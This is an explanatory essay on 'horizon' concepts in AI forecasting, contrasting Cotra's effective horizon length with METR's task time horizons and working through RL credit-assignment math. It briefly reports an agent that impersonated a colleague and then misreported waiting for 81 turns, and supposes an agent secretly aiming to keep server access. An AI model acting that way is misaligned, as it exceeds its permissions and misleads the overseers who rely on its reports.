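# Horizon-length assumptions in AI forecasts and the observed growth of agent task horizons

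## Two different things called a horizon

Forecasts of artificial intelligence use the word "horizon" for two quantities, both measured in units of time. Effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs during training before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Task time horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made effective horizon length a central input to her 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has published task time horizons since 2025.

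Because Cotra's forecast and METR's measurements both use the word "horizon", people may check the forecast directly against the measurements. This check can go wrong in several ways, because people tend to mix in two other quantities without noticing: how long an agent runs, and how far in the future the outcomes it pursues are. One example can introduce the terms and distinguish all four quantities.

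### A program that takes five hours

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Suppose an agent spends five hours writing a program, and its only feedback is a single "pass" or "fail" from automatic tests run at the end.

Long before this, during pretraining, developers gave the model enormous amounts of text and had it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every prediction, the training procedure adjusted the model to make the actual next token more likely, so the model received feedback at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits of information from a single prediction, which is the amount needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Late in pretraining, when the model already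 predicts most text fairly well, the figure is closer to 3 bits.

The five-hour job belongs to a different kind of training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final reward. The verdict on the tests is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the agent passes about half the time. If the agent passes one attempt in ten, failure is expected, so the average verdict carries only about half a bit.

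The computation is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Suppose that the model needs a trillion FLOP to produce and learn from one token, and that it writes a million tokens in its five hours. (A million is on the low side, since it is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay's guess for tasks that take people about an hour and a half.) The episode then takes 10^18 FLOP and ends in one verdict. Pretraining on a million tokens of text would take roughly the same amount of computation and supply a million corrections. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is mostly not worth learning.

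Failed tests also don't show which action caused the failure. For example, an agent might pick an unsuitable file format in the first half hour, write good code around it for three hours, and run into trouble only near the end. A simple RL method makes every action in the episode a little less likely, including writing the good code, and relies on other episodes, in which similar code went with a better format, to correct for this. Working out which of the many actions caused the reward is called credit assignment, and it looks harder the more actions there are.

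### Effective horizon length

Cotra defines horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a "perturbation", a small change to the model, improved its performance. She measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of model activity that corresponds to one second of human thought or work. According to a summary of her report by the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra gives the example of a language model. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for the model is however long it takes to process three or four words.

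She explained the issue more plainly in an interview with Filan (2021) as the question of what counts as one data point. For a model that predicts text, a data point is a word. It could also be a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a hard maths problem before checking the answer. At the far extreme, it is an animal's whole life, and the outcome is whether it reproduced.

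For the programming agent, a data point is the whole job. If the agent works at about a human pace, it takes 18,000 subjective seconds to get the first sign of whether a change to the model helped. But that number depends on the training set-up as much as on the job. Developers could run the tests every ten minutes and reward each new one that passes, and the same program would then give feedback thirty times in an episode. Cotra makes this point about making coffee, where a trainer can reward each step towards the kitchen instead of waiting for the full cup. These rewards are proxies, and a bad proxy can reward an agent for passing the early tests with a design that makes the later ones impossible to pass.

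The effective horizon can also be longer than the job. If the developers want a program that other people can still maintain in a year, five hours of work and passing tests are not enough to show that they have one. Cotra's written definition allows for this, since her list of factors that lengthen the horizon includes the time an action's consequences take to play out, noise and bias in proxy rewards, chance, and rare but very important situations.

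Her spoken account is narrower. She told Filan that she wanted to distinguish noise that developers can average away by running many attempts in parallel from delay that forces a model to do many things in a row before any reward makes sense. An image classifier that gets feedback on only one in ten of its answers has a noisy signal, but every image is still a separate one-step problem. Making coffee gives a clear signal, but only after a long sequence of steps. Both would raise the horizon under the written definition, because both increase the amount of data needed, but only making coffee would raise it under the definition she gave in the interview. So even people who use the term carefully do not always mean quite the same quantity.

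### Episode length

Episode length is how long a run lasts, and it has no single natural unit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes to outside systems, the number of agents involved and the number of sessions. The same run can be long by one measure and short by another. In one of the paper's cases, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where a repository was. It renamed its own account to that colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but the agent made only two changes outside itself, both mistakes.

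Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run. Repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long episode may mean that the task is difficult or that the agent is incompetent.

Episode length also does not convert neatly into subjective seconds. A million tokens is perhaps 750,000 words of English, which would take a person about sixty hours to read at Cotra's reading speed. By this count, the agent's five hours of clock time amount to about sixty hours of subjective time. The effective horizon of 18,000 seconds assumed that the model works at a human pace, but a fast model works more quickly.

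### Task time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 2026 METR note by one of the original paper's main authors makes the same correction, describing the figure as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate.

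So "five hours" in the example is ambiguous. A program that takes a skilled person five hours to write might take the agent one, and an agent that has been running for five hours might be stuck on something a person would finish much sooner. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A task is long in the relevant sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what was tried before. A single success does not establish a horizon, because a horizon describes success rates over many tasks.

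None of this involves how the model learned. A model trained almost entirely on next-token prediction, with feedback every fraction of a subjective second, could in principle complete the five-hour program. Its training text contains finished programs, error messages with their fixes, and people thinking aloud about what to try next. If the model does roughly what a competent programmer would do at each step, and recovers from its mistakes, enough steps add up to five hours of work. The model would then have a long task time horizon even though its training had a very short effective horizon.

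This distinction is easy to lose. Cotra's parameter concerns how often a model needs feedback while it learns, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats it as the length of planning an AI must be able to do. It concludes from METR's measurements that her shortest setting, "seconds", is ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or longer. That does not follow on Cotra's definition, since a model that learned from feedback every few seconds and could then do a day's work would be evidence for the short setting. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also uses Cotra's definition to explain why models struggle with long tasks, though it notes in a footnote that her definition differs from the group's own.

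### The time span of goals

The time span of an agent's goals is how far into the future it acts to bring about outcomes. The closest numerical measure comes from older RL systems, which discount later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ slightly below 1, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. Over an endless future, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how many steps ahead the training objective reaches. If γ is 0.99, the sum is 100 steps, or just under seven seconds for an agent that acts fifteen times a second. Cotra told Filan that the discount rates used for Atari games around 2015 implied a model that "only cared about the next 7 seconds", while those for the strategy games Dota and StarCraft in 2020 implied five to ten minutes.

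A discount factor, however, is a setting in the training objective. It limits which rewards count during training, but we can't infer from it what the trained agent ends up pursuing. Two agents could write the same five-hour program and pass the same tests with different aims. One might be disposed only to get the tests to pass. The other might be disposed to keep its access to the company's servers for as long as possible, and do good work because that helps it keep access. They could behave identically throughout the task. Success shows that an agent can sustain an effort for as long as the task needs, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent pursues anything once the task is over.

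Conversely, short episodes do not guarantee short-term goals. A person can write a one-line email as part of a ten-year plan, and an agent that had a distant goal could likewise act on it in a run of a few seconds.

### What the disagreement is about

Before AI agents could do much long work, people disagreed about what it would take to build agents that could. One side expected training for long tasks to require enormous computing power, because a model would have to practise them many times at close to their full length. AI Futures Project, though it forecasts fast progress itself, points out that a billion rounds of practice at a ten-hour video game take ten billion hours, and that nobody can have a model in a data centre practise founding a company a billion times a day. On this view, capable long-task agents would arrive late, after computing power had become far cheaper. The other side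 expected models trained on short tasks to generalise to long ones. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* gives the example of an "AI CEO", an overgrown language model that reads and sends email all day, imitates the strategy of great executives, and steers its company for years while still needing an assistant to update a spreadsheet. The executive's job would be learnable because the written record of it is abundant and compact, and its duration would hardly matter.

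Much of this depends on whether long tasks require skills that a model cannot learn from short ones. AI Futures Project suggests that people handle projects lasting years with a limited set of abilities, such as memory, organisation and planning, which let them break a large project into smaller ones. If so, a model that learned those abilities on short problems might need little practice on long ones. But if long projects also require judgement that can be learned only from consequences that take a long time to appear, the model would still need extensive training on long tasks.

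The answer matters for forecasts of danger because an agent that could do serious harm against its developers' wishes would plausibly need both the ability to carry a long plan through setbacks and goals that reach past its current task. A forecaster who assumes that both depend on expensive training over long episodes will expect years of useful and fairly harmless agents. If short-horizon training can produce the ability, the delay for the ability shrinks or disappears, but it is still unclear what happens to the goals. Task time horizon measures only the ability, so the forecaster has to decide how much a longer one should bring forward the date at which RL-trained agents are expected to become dangerous.

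## The horizon multiplier in the biological-anchors forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would then double every two and a half. In her model, the cost of training is proportional to effective horizon length, the amount of experience the AI needs per data point, so an AI that needs a year costs about 30 million times as much to train as one that needs a second.

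Nobody had built such a system, so Cotra estimated the computation it would require from biological quantities, which she called anchors. One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years. Another is all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Between these extremes are three "neural network" hypotheses, which she gave the most weight. All three assume that an artificial neural network roughly the scale of the brain would be enough, and they differ only in effective horizon length.

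### The formula

For the neural network hypotheses, Cotra estimates the training cost as:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. P is the number of parameters, the values that training sets in a neural network, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to set them.

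Cotra's central value for F is 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The brain estimate comes from her colleague Joe Carlsmith and is based mainly on synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and a computer could match each firing with one to ten FLOP. Cotra lowered this figure because a transformative model could do without some of the brain's abilities, then raised it by more because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. For example, she told Filan that eyes are smaller than cameras, take fewer resources to make, and have many more megapixels.

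Cotra's central value for P, the number of parameters, is about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain. Ordinary neural networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. To keep up with human speech, reading and reactions, a model might have to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, towards the high end, because developers would want to use fewer parameters, which would require less data.

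K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8. With this α, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points.

With these values, P^α is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by K gives 6.5 × 10^14, or 650 trillion data points. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training costs 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of H:

| Effective horizon length | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10^30 |
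| One hour | 2.3 × 10^34 |
| One year | 2 × 10^38 |

Even the smallest of these compute requirements was far beyond anything developers had tried. Google's PaLM language model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and the one-second case requires 2.6 million times as much.

Every row has the same number of data points, and only their length changes. With year-long data points, the model would need 650 trillion years of experience. Training would take far less calendar time, because many copies can gather experience at once and each can run much faster than a person. Cotra imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few hours of real time. She also told Filan that developers with 100 million data points can often process 100,000 at once and make only 1,000 updates in sequence, though she was unsure whether this would work for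 the longest horizons.

Cotra included H because she thought that extrapolating only from the data existing models needed would probably give too low an estimate for future tasks. Estimates based on existing tasks, such as short games, already include the data needed to average away those tasks' random noise, but not the extra data that longer tasks require. The tasks researchers chose for RL were getting longer, and she expected more realistic tasks to be longer still.

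### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra called H her "biggest source of uncertainty" and considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. In the interview with Filan, she ranked H second in importance, after the computing power of the brain, which affects all the anchors. The two judgements are compatible because the brain's computing power can affect more of the forecast than H does and still be less uncertain.

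Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. Within each range, she treated every tenfold step as equally likely, so a horizon between one and ten seconds is as likely as one between ten and a hundred seconds.

| Range | Effective horizon length | Middle value | Median FLOP, Cotra | Median FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 10^32 |
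| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 10^37 |

The short range starts near the shortest horizons that researchers had already trained on, and the long range ends at a horizon longer than a prehistoric person would have taken to grow up and have children.

The two sets of medians probably differ only in rounding. The middle horizons are a factor of 1,000 apart, so the medians should be too, at about 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37. These are still about a sixth of what the formula gives with central values, presumably because Cotra combined whole probability distributions. That gap hardly matters when H alone spans a factor of a billion. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report for comment, Cotra warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

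According to Epoch AI, Cotra put a 15% probability on the short range, 30% on the medium and 20% on the long. Other accounts of the draft give 20% to the short range and 15% to the long. Either way, the three ranges together get 65%, and the medium range gets the most. The remaining 35% is split among the evolution anchor (10%), the human lifetime anchor (5%), an anchor based on the human genome (10%) and the possibility that all the anchors are too low (10%). The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, of between one and 32 years. Together, it and the long range account for 25% or 30% of the probability, depending on which figures are right.

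To turn computation requirements into dates, Cotra also estimated how quickly developers could afford to meet them. Epoch AI reports that she expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025. If all three trends continued, developers could afford a run 1,000 times as demanding after about eight years. At that rate, moving H from a second to a year would delay transformative AI by about 19 years. The delay in the model can be longer because she limited how far each trend could go. For example, spending could not exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

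Combining all the anchors gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2031. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and moved it to 2040 two years later.

### Why long horizons seemed likely

Cotra guessed that short-horizon training could be enough to automate more than 5% of the valuable work that people did in 2020, or at least make it much more efficient. One of her examples is a customer-service model that first learns to predict text, then imitates transcripts of real calls, and finally learns from people's ratings of its answers. Its horizon would be at most the few minutes of a call, and probably much shorter, because much of the job is producing sensible English and a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

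Cotra proposed something similar for programming, at a time when AI coding tools mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. Developers could train a model to predict code, then use RL to reward code that ran without errors, passed tests or satisfied a reviewer. She classed this as short-horizon training too. That classification is relevant to comparisons with METR's results, which are about software tasks, although she had in mind faster routine coding rather than projects that take a person many hours.

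She argued that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, an ability that short-horizon training did not provide. A model that took over a large share of jobs would have to learn each one while doing it. A model that transformed the economy by speeding up science would have to master new ideas that were not in its training data, with little help from human researchers, who could not keep up.

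Existing training methods were nowhere near that efficient. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI's Dota system for 7,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

Cotra blamed stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which slightly adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of data. It applies the same rule to every piece of data, while a person can work out what a particular experience implies. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that they would soon write a learning procedure as good as a human's. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which an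 inefficient procedure trains a model that has its own, more efficient way of learning.

The argument for long horizons comes from how animals evolved the ability to learn new skills. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and circus animals can learn complicated routines over weeks or months, though none of these skills was part of the life their ancestors evolved for. Cotra took this as a sign that natural selection had improved learning itself, through changes in brain structure, motivation, attention and how the young develop. Natural selection gets feedback when an animal reproduces or fails to, which took months or years for most of the relevant history. So it might take about that much experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

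In this argument, Cotra takes only the length of a generation from evolution and assumes that gradient descent searches far more efficiently than natural selection did. The evolution anchor is separate and assumes that developers must repeat all of evolution's search.

She suggested that such training might put a population of AI agents in rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate for several subjective years per episode. Competition with increasingly clever rivals would favour general intelligence, as it may have done among human ancestors. OpenAI had already trained small teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents had developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. Developers could also train agents without competition, by setting ordinary problems, such as proving a theorem, and giving feedback only after years of subjective work.

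### What it would cost to learn a video game in an hour

By 2020 meta-learning had produced only modest results. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but Cotra thought these were mostly tasks a person would understand from the description alone and finish within a minute. One explanation was that researchers had not yet tried large enough models or long enough horizons. To test whether this was plausible, she estimated the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person.

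She assumed a horizon of one subjective hour, since people take a few hours to get good at a new game. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and chose 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The number of data points is then 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 65 billion, each an hour long. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and 10^11 FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (The report prints 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, which would give a cost about 17 times higher, but her stated result matches 3 billion parameters.)

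At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, the training would have cost about $200 million. Cotra concluded that it was unsurprising nobody had done it, given how little such a model would be worth. The lack of good meta-learning was therefore compatible with her theory but does not give it much support, because researchers would also have failed if their methods were wrong, or if the models were too small and the horizon made little difference.

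The choice of one hour also points to a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Natural selection works through reproduction, so its feedback took a generation, but a developer can compare two learners by giving both a new game and checking their scores an hour later. A generation is therefore not necessarily the shortest feedback loop that would work. Long feedback would still be necessary if the important differences between learners appeared only over months, such as how well they learn a profession. Cotra called the generation length a "naive" default and listed several reasons why the real figure might be much lower.

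### Why the horizon might be short

People can often judge an action long before its consequences arrive. For example, parents praise a child for brushing their teeth, and the child, who wants approval now, ends up with healthy teeth decades later. Human overseers could similarly reward an AI for steps that they expect to pay off. Developers could also train the AI to imitate experts, whose behaviour already reflects what they know about the long term. Cotra notes that if judging good work takes a much smaller model than doing it, a modest amount of human feedback would be enough to train an automatic judge, which could supply all the rewards for the larger model.

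Developers could also build long reasoning out of short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company might compare the offer with the company's value, then ask how many more users would justify a higher price and whether the company could realistically get them. Each step is quick, and a model could learn to make such steps from quick feedback. Developers could have the model chain many steps together to reach a decision, then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned roughly this way, by searching through many possible moves and training its network to predict the result of the search.

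Some skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones without any special method. In Cotra's example, a large model that practises arithmetic on numbers with more and more digits would probably learn the actual rules, which work for numbers of any length, because they are the simplest way to get all the answers right. She expected some generalisation of this kind because people can plan more than a generation ahead, although evolution never gave them feedback over periods that long.

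Some valuable work also comes in fairly short episodes. A venture capitalist looks into a company, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next one. An AI that did this part of the job very well could be worth a lot, even if it could not maintain a professional relationship for years. And when results take years to appear, the agent may only need to act at the beginning. Developers can simulate what happens next, which Cotra expected to take much less computation than running the agent the whole time.

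She thought it would take years to build the tools and experience to use these methods fully, so a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her model left this out, though she wrote that a more accurate version would increase the probability of short horizons over time. The omission makes the forecast too late, unless one counts shorter horizons as part of the general algorithmic progress she modelled separately.

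### When a task needs both short and long feedback

The last of Cotra's reasons is that long-horizon skills may be simple and need few examples. She imagines an agent with a complicated body that has to learn to walk. It gets a reward if it walks left for 10,000 time steps, and nothing if it does anything else. Learning to control the body is hard, but the agent gets feedback at almost every step. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but the lesson itself is trivial. If N data points go to the short-horizon skill and M to the long-horizon one, the effective horizon of the whole problem might be the average:

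H = (N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

H is about 2 if one data point in 10,000 is long, about 100 if one in 100 is, and about 1,000 if one in ten is. Long examples therefore account for most of the training compute well before they make up most of the data. The effective horizon stays short only if long-horizon skills need very few examples, not just fewer than short-horizon skills do.

Cotra saw some evidence for this in Dota. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system reached a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast, precise fighting made up for a mediocre overall strategy. She later mentioned a longer horizon to Filan, five to ten minutes, for strategy games of that period. But she doubted that anyone could measure how much of a network goes to each skill, or that networks divide up so neatly. Dota may also have been a favourable case, because quick reactions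 can win a game despite mediocre strategy, which they can't do in a task like a lawsuit.

People she spoke to disagreed about the average horizon for a transformative model. Some expected nearly all of the training to be next-token prediction. The model would learn useful concepts from text, where feedback is constant, and then need only a little further training for each job. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to involve long-horizon skills, especially the ability to learn over months or years. If 1% of the data points last a year, the effective horizon is still more than three and a half days.

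A third possibility was that each timescale would need less data than the one before. Cotra modelled this with ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), each ten times as long as the last. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon, which is the average across all the data, is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Even in the 15-minute case, the longest timescale accounts for more than half of the average, with only about one data point in two million. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of this very rare data a model needs, which nobody could observe in 2020.

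The human genome might limit how much long-horizon data a model needs for learning to learn. It holds about 750 million bytes, and whatever evolution discovered about how to learn has to fit into them. If a model needed one year-long data point for each byte, and the rest of its 650 trillion data points were short, the year-long ones would add only about 36 seconds to the average horizon. Cotra found this idea more convincing than the other reading of the genome anchor, in which researchers would quickly design a network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes, but she was sceptical of both. If learning to learn needed so little long-horizon data, the video-game model would have cost only two or three million dollars, and researchers who had tried meta-learning should have had more success.

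Cotra began her investigation inclined to think that long-horizon training would account for most of the cost, but ended it very uncertain. She noted that differing intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over timelines among people she had talked to.

### Whether the horizon is well defined

Not all readers of the draft were convinced that H was a usable quantity. One asked what its units were, since Cotra defines it as an amount of data but measures it in seconds. Subjective seconds measure data by how long a human takes to process it, so the units in the formula cancel. The same reader's other objection is harder to answer. Cotra defines H as how much data it takes to tell whether a small change improved the model, but the formula requires the length of one useful training example. The definition does not guarantee that these are the same.

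Another reader questioned why training computation should rise in direct proportion to H. Cotra agreed that the form of the relationship was a large source of uncertainty, and said this had led her to give more weight both to short horizons and to computation requirements higher than any of her anchors. But she expected proportional growth in simple artificial cases. For example, if developers inserted a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game, she expected training computation to double. Blank frames are an easy case, though, because they add length without adding anything to learn from. A longer real task may be harder in other ways, but it may also contain more useful intermediate feedback. Researchers later tested the effect of horizon length in small RL environments.

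The definition is also hard to apply to training in stages. Cotra's formula describes a model that learns one transformative task, with a single H for the whole process. If developers first train a model on text and then briefly on a long task, the average horizon over all the training can be seconds even though the task takes days. Someone who sets H equal to the length of the task will then overestimate the training compute by a factor of thousands.

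Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* raises two main objections to using H in forecasts. One is that even when a task gives slow feedback, a developer can do most of the training where feedback is quick, by starting with easier versions of the task or transferring skills from other tasks. The paper compares balancing a pole on one's hand, which gives feedback in less than a second, with running a company, where feedback can take months or years. The difference could be as much as a factor of 100 million. Epoch suggested that the formula might still work if forecasters applied it separately to each stage of training, but had not tested this.

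The other objection is that H is very hard to measure. A forecaster could fit it from experiments, but experienced teams had already made mistakes measuring how data requirements grow with model size, the simpler part of the formula. Published estimates of the exponent α for that growth ranged from about 0.3 to 1.6. Epoch considered 1 the most likely value, partly because the most careful experiment on language models had found it. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, raising α from 0.8 to 1 would multiply the data requirement by nearly 800 if K stayed the same, though changing α would also require a new estimate of K.

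The alternative is to guess H from the nature of the task. Epoch thinks this usually gives too high a number because, for example, someone learning to run a company gets most of the relevant feedback long before the annual results. Nobody knows how to break such a job into its feedback loops or how much each one matters. Epoch therefore sees little point in trying to improve on Cotra's three broad ranges, but suggests giving the shorter ones more weight because researchers have often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

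## Why credit assignment was expected to make long tasks expensive to learn

Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to the horizon because it keeps the number of data points fixed and lengthens each one. This is right if a model needs the same number of attempts to learn a long task as a short one. But an agent that is scored only at the end of each attempt also has to learn which of its actions affected the score, and this could take more attempts as the number of actions grows. Depending on the task and the learning method, the number of attempts needed may stay about the same, rise in proportion to the number of actions, or rise exponentially.

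### One reward for every action

Developers usually train language models with RL by policy-gradient methods. A model with parameters θ gives every possible action a in a situation s some probability, written π(a | s). After an episode of T actions that ends with reward R, the simplest method estimates how to change the parameters as:

ĝ = R × [∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T | s_T)]

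Each term in the brackets is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The same R multiplies every term, so a success makes every action in the episode more likely, including the bad ones. Developers usually subtract the average reward from R first, and use the difference, called the "advantage", so that a worse-than-average result makes the actions less likely.

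*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. Common methods such as GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem, give the same advantage to every token in an attempt. Zhang considers this a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes. A solution to a hard competition maths problem can take 30,000 tokens, but agents often produce 100,000 to 500,000 over dozens of turns. A single shared advantage is less informative in these longer episodes.

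### How noise grows with the number of steps

Suppose an agent makes T decisions, each worth one point if right, and gets each right half the time. It learns only its total score. One decision changes the score by one point, but luck in the others typically changes it by about √T/2, which is five points for 100 decisions. To find out whether a choice helped, the agent can compare its average scores with and without that choice. Reducing the chance variation in this comparison to half a point would take about 400 attempts for 100 decisions and about 40,000 attempts for 10,000 decisions.

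The same noise appears in the policy-gradient estimate. Let r_t be the points from step t minus their average, and let g_t be the term ∇log π for the action at that step. For simplicity, treat g_t as a single number. Assume that the steps are independent, that r_t depends only on the action at step t, and that r_t has variance v and g_t has variance σ² at every step. The average of g_t is zero because a model can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. The growth in noise then depends on whether the steps share parameters.

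If every step has its own parameters, the estimate for step k is:

R × g_k = r_k g_k + (the sum of all the other r_t) × g_k

The term r_k g_k is what the agent would get from immediate feedback on step k. The rest averages zero but has a variance of (T − 1)vσ². Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N, so N has to rise in proportion to T to keep the noise constant. Each episode is T steps long, so the total experience rises with T², and a task 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as much.

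A language model uses the same network for every token, so its steps share parameters. The estimate is then:

R × (g₁ + … + g_T) = (r₁ + … + r_T) × (g₁ + … + g_T)

Multiplying this out gives T² products. Of these, T pair an action with its own points, and they add up to a signal proportional to T. The other T² − T pair an action with points from a different step. They average zero but add noise proportional to √(T² − T), or roughly T. Signal and noise grow at the same rate, so the number of episodes needed no longer depends on T, and total experience grows only in proportion to T, as Cotra's formula assumes. With immediate feedback at every step, total experience would not grow at all.

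Sharing parameters helps this much only because every step trains the same behavior. If a single step decides the outcome, like the choice of file format in the five-hour programming job, the signal stays the same size while the other T − 1 actions still add noise. The number of episodes needed then rises with T again, and total experience with T², even though the steps share parameters. Real tasks presumably lie between these cases.

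*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also argues that the variance of the gradient estimate should grow nearly linearly with T, because the estimate sums T uncorrelated terms. Evolution strategies vary the model's parameters instead of its individual actions, so this source of noise does not depend on T. The paper also discusses the usual remedy, discounting, which reduces this noise and was critical to RL's success on Atari games. But discounting biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects, and long tasks often depend on such effects.

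A developer can also measure an action's contribution directly by saving the situation just before the action, trying a different action from the same point, and comparing the results. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased measure of the action's contribution, provided that the developer restores everything that could affect the outcome and continues both versions in the same way. Restoring an earlier point is easy in a chain of reasoning, but hard once an agent has acted on the outside world, for example by sending an email.

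A log of past runs cannot always replace such a comparison. For example, an agent might use tool A under one hidden server setting and tool B under the other, and always succeed. Tool A might work under both settings and B under only one, or the reverse. The logs would be the same in either case, so no amount of logged text could show which tool is better on average.

### When no attempt succeeds

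These calculations assume that the agent succeeds often enough for successful attempts to be compared with failed ones. If every attempt fails, every reward is the same, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing about how to do the task.

When every step has to go right, an agent is less likely to succeed at a longer task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^T of its attempts at a task with T steps, or 37% with 100 steps and about one in 23,000 with 1,000 steps. Group methods try to increase the chance of a success by making several attempts at the same problem. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the probability that at least one of G attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate for a single attempt. With 16 attempts per group, an agent that succeeds once in 23,000 tries would succeed in only about one group in 1,400.

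*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RL for language models, compares the problem to estimating the probability of rare events. An automatic checker removes much of the noise in human ratings but does not make successes more common. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of the number of possible solutions, which often grows exponentially with the horizon. Its aim is therefore to find methods that let an agent trained to reach nearby goals succeed at distant ones.

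The exponential also means that a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise an agent's success rate. If reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, the success rate on the 1,000-step task goes from one in 23,000 to 37%. Learning the same long task by exploration, with the same reward, can therefore be practically impossible for an agent that starts with no skill but quite manageable for one that is already competent.

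### How much a verdict can teach

The information in a pass-or-fail reward depends on how predictable the result is. If the agent passes with probability p, the average verdict carries:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

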